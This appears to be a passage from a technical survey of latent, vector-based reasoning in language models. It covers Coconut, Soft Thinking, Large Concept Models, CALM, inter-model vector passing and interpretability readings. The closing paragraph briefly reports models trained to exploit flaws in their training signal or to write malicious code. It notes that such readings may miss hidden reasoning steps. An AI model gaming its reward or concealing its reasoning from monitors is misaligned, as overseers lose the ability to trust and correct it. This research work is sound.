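As described earlier, swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed Sonnet's answers about a passage, but Sonnet could still continue the passage in Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens about equally often in both kinds of task, so the readings alone couldn't show which task depended on it.

In a similar experiment, Sonnet read text with lines of roughly equal length. When it only had to continue the text, it broke its lines at about the right width, but no numbers appeared in the J-lens. Swapping the vectors that represent numbers in the forties with those for the sixties didn't move the line break. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared at 20 token positions, and the swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked for the first letter of that number, the swap changed the answer from F to S. The model seems to track line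 length in some other form and to convert it to these number vectors only when a question requires it.

The researchers also tested Sonnet on fourteen tasks while removing the ten strongest J-lens directions at each position, as in the earlier test on questions with an unstated step. They kept the directions for words the model was likely to say next, and repeated the removal over three different ranges of layers. Even the most extensive removal hardly changed scores on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification, judgements of grammar, or finding an answer in a given text. Scores for analogies, summaries, translation and decoding a simple cipher fell well below those of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

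This pattern might also arise because the removal impaired the model's ability to find words, since J-lens vectors are defined by their effect on words. Most of the tasks that the model could still do require it to choose or copy an answer, while most of those it failed require it to find its own words. But on school maths problems, the removal harmed Sonnet's performance much less when it wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly. This is evidence against the explanation, because writing out the reasoning takes far more words. The written steps apparently replaced values that the model would otherwise have had to keep in its activations.

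### Feeding a vector back as the next input

Writing a step down also loses information. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) points out that the final vector may support several next steps, while the chosen word records only one. If a model gives "left" a probability of 51% and "right" 49%, the text contains only "left". Some trace of "right" survives in the stored keys and values, but each layer can read only those stored by the same layer. The first layers at the next position therefore get the word "left" but nothing else that the last layers computed.

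Coconut (short for "chain of continuous thought") removes this restriction. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, replaced the usual input

next input = embedding of the chosen token

with

next input = h

where h is the final vector at the current position, after the model's own rescaling. They call each vector used in this way a *continuous thought*. Special tokens mark where the thoughts begin and end, and the number of thoughts is fixed in advance.

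The model learns to use these inputs in stages, from written solutions. Suppose a training example solves the problem above in three steps, 4 + 17 = 21, 21 × 2 = 42 and 42 + 7 = 49. In the first stage, the model learns to write all three steps. In the next, two continuous thoughts replace the first step, and the model writes the remaining two steps. Four thoughts then replace the first two steps, and finally six thoughts replace all three. The loss covers only the remaining text, so the thoughts have to help the model predict that text but don't have to encode the deleted steps.

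Hao and colleagues trained GPT-2 in this way on school maths problems (GSM8K) and on two sets of logic puzzles. They designed one of these sets, ProsQA, to require planning. Its puzzles consist of statements such as "every dax is a wug" and a question about which of two categories something belongs to. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Training | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
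| Written reasoning | 42.9 | 98.8 | 77.5 |
| Answers only | 16.5 | 93.8 | 76.7 |
| Coconut | 34.1 | 99.8 | 97.0 |
| Coconut without the stages | 14.4 | 52.4 | 76.1 |
| Stages, with the steps deleted and nothing in their place | 21.6 | 99.9 | 95.5 |
| Stages, with a fixed "pause" token in place of each thought | 24.1 | 100.0 | 96.6 |

Coconut needed far fewer steps than written reasoning, for example 8 instead of 25 on GSM8K. But the last two rows show that most of its success on the logic puzzles came from the staged training, since a model that went through the same stages without any continuous thoughts did almost as well. Feeding the vector back made a clear difference only on GSM8K, where it scored about ten percentage points higher than pause tokens.

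### The claim of parallel search

Hao and colleagues proposed that one continuous thought can hold several lines of search at once. To test this, they let the model produce one or two thoughts on a ProsQA puzzle, then made it continue in words and recorded the probability of each possible next category. In one puzzle, "lempus" had the highest probability after the first thought, 0.33. After the second, "rorpus", on a different branch, had a probability of 0.87. A model that wrote down its best guess at each step would have followed "lempus". The researchers compared the model's search to *breadth-first search*, which explores all branches one level at a time.

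Later tests contradict this account for the kind of model that Hao and colleagues trained. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, reproduced Coconut's scores and the apparent search pattern. But the pattern also appeared in a model with pause tokens, which feeds no vector back. They then removed the continuous thoughts when the trained models answered:

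| Model | ProsQA | Thoughts removed | GSM8K | Thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Pause tokens | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |

On ProsQA, the thoughts made no difference. In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) found the same in GPT-2 and three newer models, which lost at most one percentage point. In their Coconut model, the final answer was already the strongest candidate before the first thought, so the model had apparently found it while reading the question.

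The thoughts clearly improve accuracy on GSM8K, but the drop from 35.7% to 7.7% overstates how much. A model trained on answers alone gets 16.5%, so part of the drop must come from removing something the original model had learned to rely on. The comparison with pause tokens gives a better estimate.

Parallel search may still be possible. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also trained small models from scratch on a simplified ProsQA, and these did depend on their thoughts. A two-layer model was 94.5% accurate with the thoughts and 13.8% accurate without them. The vectors reflected uncertainty between the correct next step and other possible steps. Widening the vectors improved accuracy much more than adding layers did, as one would expect if several candidates have to share one vector. The pretrained models didn't need parallel search because they could solve the puzzles in a single pass.

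### Successors to Coconut

CODI, one of the models in the table, is trained differently, using a "teacher" that writes out its reasoning and a "student" that uses continuous thoughts. The student learns to give the right answer and to match the teacher's activations at certain steps (*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, 2026). In Aswal and colleagues' tests, CODI scored 41.8% on GSM8K, compared with 41.9% for written reasoning. This makes it the better evidence that continuous thoughts can replace written steps, at least in a model as small as GPT-2.

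Soft Thinking needs no training. According to *Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (2026), it feeds back an average of all the token embeddings, weighted by their probabilities:

next input = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + p₃e₃ + …

If the model gives "left" a probability of 51% and "right" 49%, the next input lies about halfway between their embeddings. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found that this mixed input rarely keeps both options open, even though it should. In QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason in writing, they replaced the mixed input with the embedding of the most likely token. The activations barely changed, with an average cosine similarity of 0.996 between the original and new activations.

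One reason is that a single word usually had nearly all the weight. The average entropy of the weights was 0.18, about the same as for two words weighted 96% and 4%. When the weights are more balanced, pretrained models still tend to settle on one option. *Verbalizable Representations* replaced the name of a country with a mixture of two countries' embeddings. In Sonnet's early layers, the activation moved smoothly as the proportions changed. From 38% of the model's depth, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. A model therefore has to learn to keep mixed inputs apart before it can follow both.

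Longer chains of vector thoughts haven't improved results the way longer written reasoning does. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) trained Coconut with 6 to 21 thoughts on maths problems. Accuracy stayed between 31% and 33%, while the speed advantage shrank from 3.1 times to 1.4 times. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026) reports that Coconut's reasoning pattern collapses when the trained model is used, and that correcting this raised its accuracy substantially. Some of the poor results may therefore come from the training method rather than from reasoning with vectors.

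### Predicting whole sentences

Coconut still reads and writes tokens. Meta's Large Concept Model (LCM), which Barrault, Duquenne and colleagues (2024) describe in *Large Concept Models*, uses one vector per sentence. It has three parts:

- An encoder called SONAR turns each sentence into a vector of 1,024 numbers. It handles text in 200 languages and speech in 76.
- A transformer reads the vectors so far and predicts the next one.
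- A decoder turns the predicted vector back into a sentence, in any of the 200 languages.

Only the transformer is trained for the new task. The largest version has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 142 billion sentences. These average 19 tokens each, so its input sequences are much shorter than a token model's.

The main difficulty is that a text can continue in many ways. A token model handles this by giving each possible token a probability, but no list could contain every possible sentence. The simplest alternative is to predict one vector and minimise its squared distance from the true one. Suppose two next sentences are equally likely, with vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Predicting either gives an error of 0 half the time and 4 the other half, for an average of 2. Training therefore favours the average of the two vectors, (0, 0), which matches neither sentence but always gives an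 error of 1.

The average of two sentences' vectors can decode to a fluent sentence whose meaning differs from both. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) averaged the SONAR vectors of two restaurant reviews, one describing terrible food and slow service and the other excellent food and prompt service. The result decoded to a sentence describing excellent food and slow service.

Barrault and colleagues saw the effect of averaging in their first model. On a set of short stories, its predicted vectors were closer to the true next sentence (a distance of 0.18) than those of their better models (0.23 to 0.24). This advantage disappeared when the vectors were decoded into text and encoded again. Stories from the first model scored 0.48 out of 1 for coherence.

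The better models use *diffusion*, the method behind many image generators. They start from a random vector and remove noise from it in many small steps, guided by the sentences so far. Different starting vectors lead to different continuations, so the model produces one of them instead of an average of them all. Diffusion raised coherence to 0.94–0.97. A token model of similar size, trained on the same data, scored 0.98.

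The table compares the 7-billion-parameter LCM with token models on summarizing news articles from two collections, CNN DailyMail and XSum. Overlap measures how much wording a summary shares with a human-written one, and fluency is a classifier's score from 0 to 1.

| Summaries by | Overlap, CNN | Fluency, CNN | Overlap, XSum | Fluency, XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCM | 36.5 | 0.77 | 23.7 | 0.68 |
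| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.0 | 0.97 | 20.4 | 0.94 |
| Mistral-7B | 36.1 | 0.97 | 21.2 | 0.92 |
| Gemma-7B | 31.1 | 0.96 | 18.2 | 0.77 |
| Humans | – | 0.85 | – | 0.99 |

The LCM had the highest overlap and the lowest fluency in both collections. Barrault and colleagues suggest that fluency classifiers prefer the style of token models, since the human summaries for CNN also scored lower than those models. But the human summaries for XSum scored highest, so this preference can't explain the LCM's fluency score of 0.68 there. The LCM also covered the main ideas of an article less well than the other models. When it expanded a summary into a longer text, its fluency on CNN fell to 0.47, compared with 0.84 for Llama.

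The LCM's clearest success was with languages other than English. Although it had been trained only on English, it scored 20.2 for overlap across six languages that Llama officially supports, against Llama's 19.7. It also did well in languages with little training text, such as Burmese and Hausa. This was largely because the encoder and decoder had already been trained on all of these languages.

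Sentence vectors are also fragile, since a small change to a vector can make it decode to something quite different. Links, reference numbers and figures were among the most fragile, which is a serious problem for text where details matter. Training the decoder on noisy vectors helped.

*SONAR-LLM* (2025) keeps the sentence vectors but changes the loss. It passes each predicted vector through the fixed decoder and measures how much probability the decoder gives to the tokens of the true next sentence. The loss therefore penalizes a vector that is close to the right one but decodes badly. Training also doesn't need diffusion, because the decoder's token probabilities can represent uncertainty about the wording.

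### Predicting a few tokens at a time

Shorter units are easier to reconstruct exactly. In *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained an autoencoder that compresses four tokens into one vector. A vector of ten numbers was enough to recover more than 99.9% of the tokens, but a tiny error in those numbers could produce unrelated text. So they used 128 numbers and added noise during training. The new vectors could be off by about 0.3 in every entry and still decode with the same accuracy.

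Their model, CALM, generates each vector in one step instead of by diffusion. To avoid averaging, it uses the *energy loss*:

loss = 2 × average |x − y| − average |x − x′|

Here y is the true vector, and x and x′ are two independent samples from the model. The first term rewards samples close to the truth, and the second rewards variety. Suppose the true value is 1 or −1 with equal probability. A model that always outputs 0 has a loss of 2 × 1 − 0 = 2, and so does one that always outputs 1. A model that outputs 1 half the time and −1 the other half has a loss of 2 × 1 − 1 = 1. The loss is lowest when the model's outputs have the same distribution as the true values.

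CALM can produce samples but can't compute their probabilities, so the usual measure of prediction error doesn't apply. Shao and colleagues devised a score that needs only samples and used it to compare CALM with ordinary transformers. A higher score is better.

| Model | Parameters | Training compute (10²⁰ operations) | Compute per token of output (10⁸ operations) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
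| Transformer-S | 281 million | 6.6 | 4.4 | 6.05 |
| Transformer-M | 465 million | 11.9 | 7.9 | 7.07 |
| Transformer-L | 849 million | 22.5 | 15.0 | 8.98 |
| CALM-M | 371 million | 3.7 | 2.9 | 5.72 |
| CALM-L | 735 million | 7.7 | 4.6 | 6.58 |
| CALM-XL | 1.82 billion | 19.5 | 9.4 | 8.53 |

CALM saves compute when generating text. CALM-XL scored 8.53, while a transformer using the same compute per token would score about 7.5, based on interpolation between the transformers' scores. The advantage in training compute disappears at the largest size, where a transformer trained with the same compute would also score about 8.5. CALM did worse than a transformer when each vector stood for only one token, so its gains come from taking fewer steps. Performance dropped noticeably with eight tokens per vector.

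A model can also avoid averaging by choosing from a fixed list of learned concepts, because it can then give each concept a probability, as it does with tokens. The model in *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (2026) predicts such concepts over a shortened sequence, alongside the usual tokens. Adding six layers for concepts raised its average score on standard tests by only 0.8 points, to 40.9, and adding ten raised it by only 0.2.

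### Passing vectors between models

When several models work together, they usually exchange text. Pham and colleagues (2023), cited by Hao and colleagues, instead had models debate a question by exchanging embeddings. Embeddings could preserve the alternatives that a written message leaves out, but the receiving model must be able to interpret the vectors.

Two copies of the same model use the same coordinates, so one can continue directly from the other's activations. It can also reuse the other's *cache*, the stored keys and values for the text so far. It then continues exactly as if it had processed the text, which avoids repeating that computation but adds no information. A cache is much larger than the text. For each token, the smallest GPT-2 stores a 768-number key and a 768-number value in every one of its 12 layers, or 18,432 numbers in total.

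A vector passed between different models has to be translated. Suppose "cat" is (1, 0) and "dog" is (0, 1) in the sender, while "cat" is (0, 2) and "dog" is (1, 0) in the receiver. If the sender's cat vector is passed on unchanged, it means "dog" in the receiver. Multiplying by the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (2, 0) translates both vectors correctly. It also translates mixtures, so one unit of cat and half a unit of dog, (1, 0.5), becomes (0.5, 2). For real models, researchers can fit such a matrix to pairs of activations from the same texts, and the matrix need not be square if the models have different numbers of dimensions. The similar geometry that Hu and colleagues found across models suggests that a simple map could preserve many relations between concepts, but researchers would still have to fit it. Passing a cache is harder, because every layer needs its own map and the models may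 have different numbers of layers.

SoftCoT, another system described in *Hybrid Reasoning Agents*, uses a learned map of this kind. A small assistant model reads the question and produces a few vectors. A projection converts them into the larger model's space, and the larger model uses them to write its answer. Only the projection is trained, and both models' parameters stay fixed.

A test of whether exchanging vectors is worthwhile should compare the receiver's answers after it gets vectors with its answers after it reads a written message from the same sender. Comparing the vector-based answers with those the receiver gives when working alone would also count the benefit of having a second model.

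### How vectors compare with text

The table summarises the trade-offs.

| Form of computation | Information per step | Protection against small errors | Extra training | What people can read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | one token | choosing a token | none required | all the written steps |
| Silent steps in an ordinary model | one vector per layer | none guaranteed | none | J-lens readings |
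| Vectors fed back | one vector | none guaranteed | usually a staged course or a teacher | uncertain decodings |
| Sentence and chunk vectors | a sentence or a few tokens | a decoder trained on noise | a new model | every decoded vector |
| Vectors passed between models | a vector or a cache | none guaranteed | a map, unless the models are copies | only the text that follows |

A token from Kimi K3's vocabulary carries at most 17.3 bits, while one of the model's activations takes up 114,688 bits at 16 bits per number. But a model can't use most of this capacity if the message has to survive small errors. CALM's four tokens hold at most 68 bits. Its fragile version fits them into ten numbers, or almost seven bits per number, while its robust version needs 128 numbers, or about half a bit per number.

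Text is robust to small errors because the vocabulary is limited. If an activation is slightly off but the model still picks the right token, the next step starts from that token's exact embedding, without the error. A vector that is fed back directly keeps its error. If each step increased the error by 20%, it would be about three times as large after six steps and 38 times as large after twenty. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes this accumulation of noise as a drawback of keeping several paths open. The accumulation may help explain why Coconut didn't improve with more thoughts. But when a model writes a wrong word, that word stays in the text. In one ProsQA puzzle, a model that wrote out its reasoning reached a dead end and then invented a rule to get out of it.

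Training on written reasoning is also faster per example, because all the tokens are known in advance and the model can process them together in one pass. With Coconut, each thought depends on the one before, so an example with six thoughts takes seven passes in sequence. Coconut also needs written solutions to learn from. Without the training stages that use them, it did no better than a model trained on answers alone.

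People can read written reasoning, although it may leave out what determined the answer, and they can decode each sentence that an LCM predicts. Continuous thoughts are harder to interpret. Hao and colleagues found that the first thought in a maths problem often decoded to an intermediate value. But Aswal and colleagues found such values at least as often in the pause-token model as in CODI, and the order of the values matched the written steps less closely later in the solution. Finding a correct intermediate value in a vector is therefore weak evidence of how the model reached its answer.

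Silent reasoning in ordinary models is also partly visible. *Verbalizable Representations* applied the J-lens to two models trained to misbehave. The lens showed "reward" and "bias" in one that exploited flaws in its training signal, and "secretly" and "trick" in one that tended to write malicious code. Natural language autoencoders can give fuller descriptions, though with some false details. These readings are most useful as leads for further tests. A reading that shows no sign of a hidden step doesn't rule one out, as the experiment with line lengths shows.
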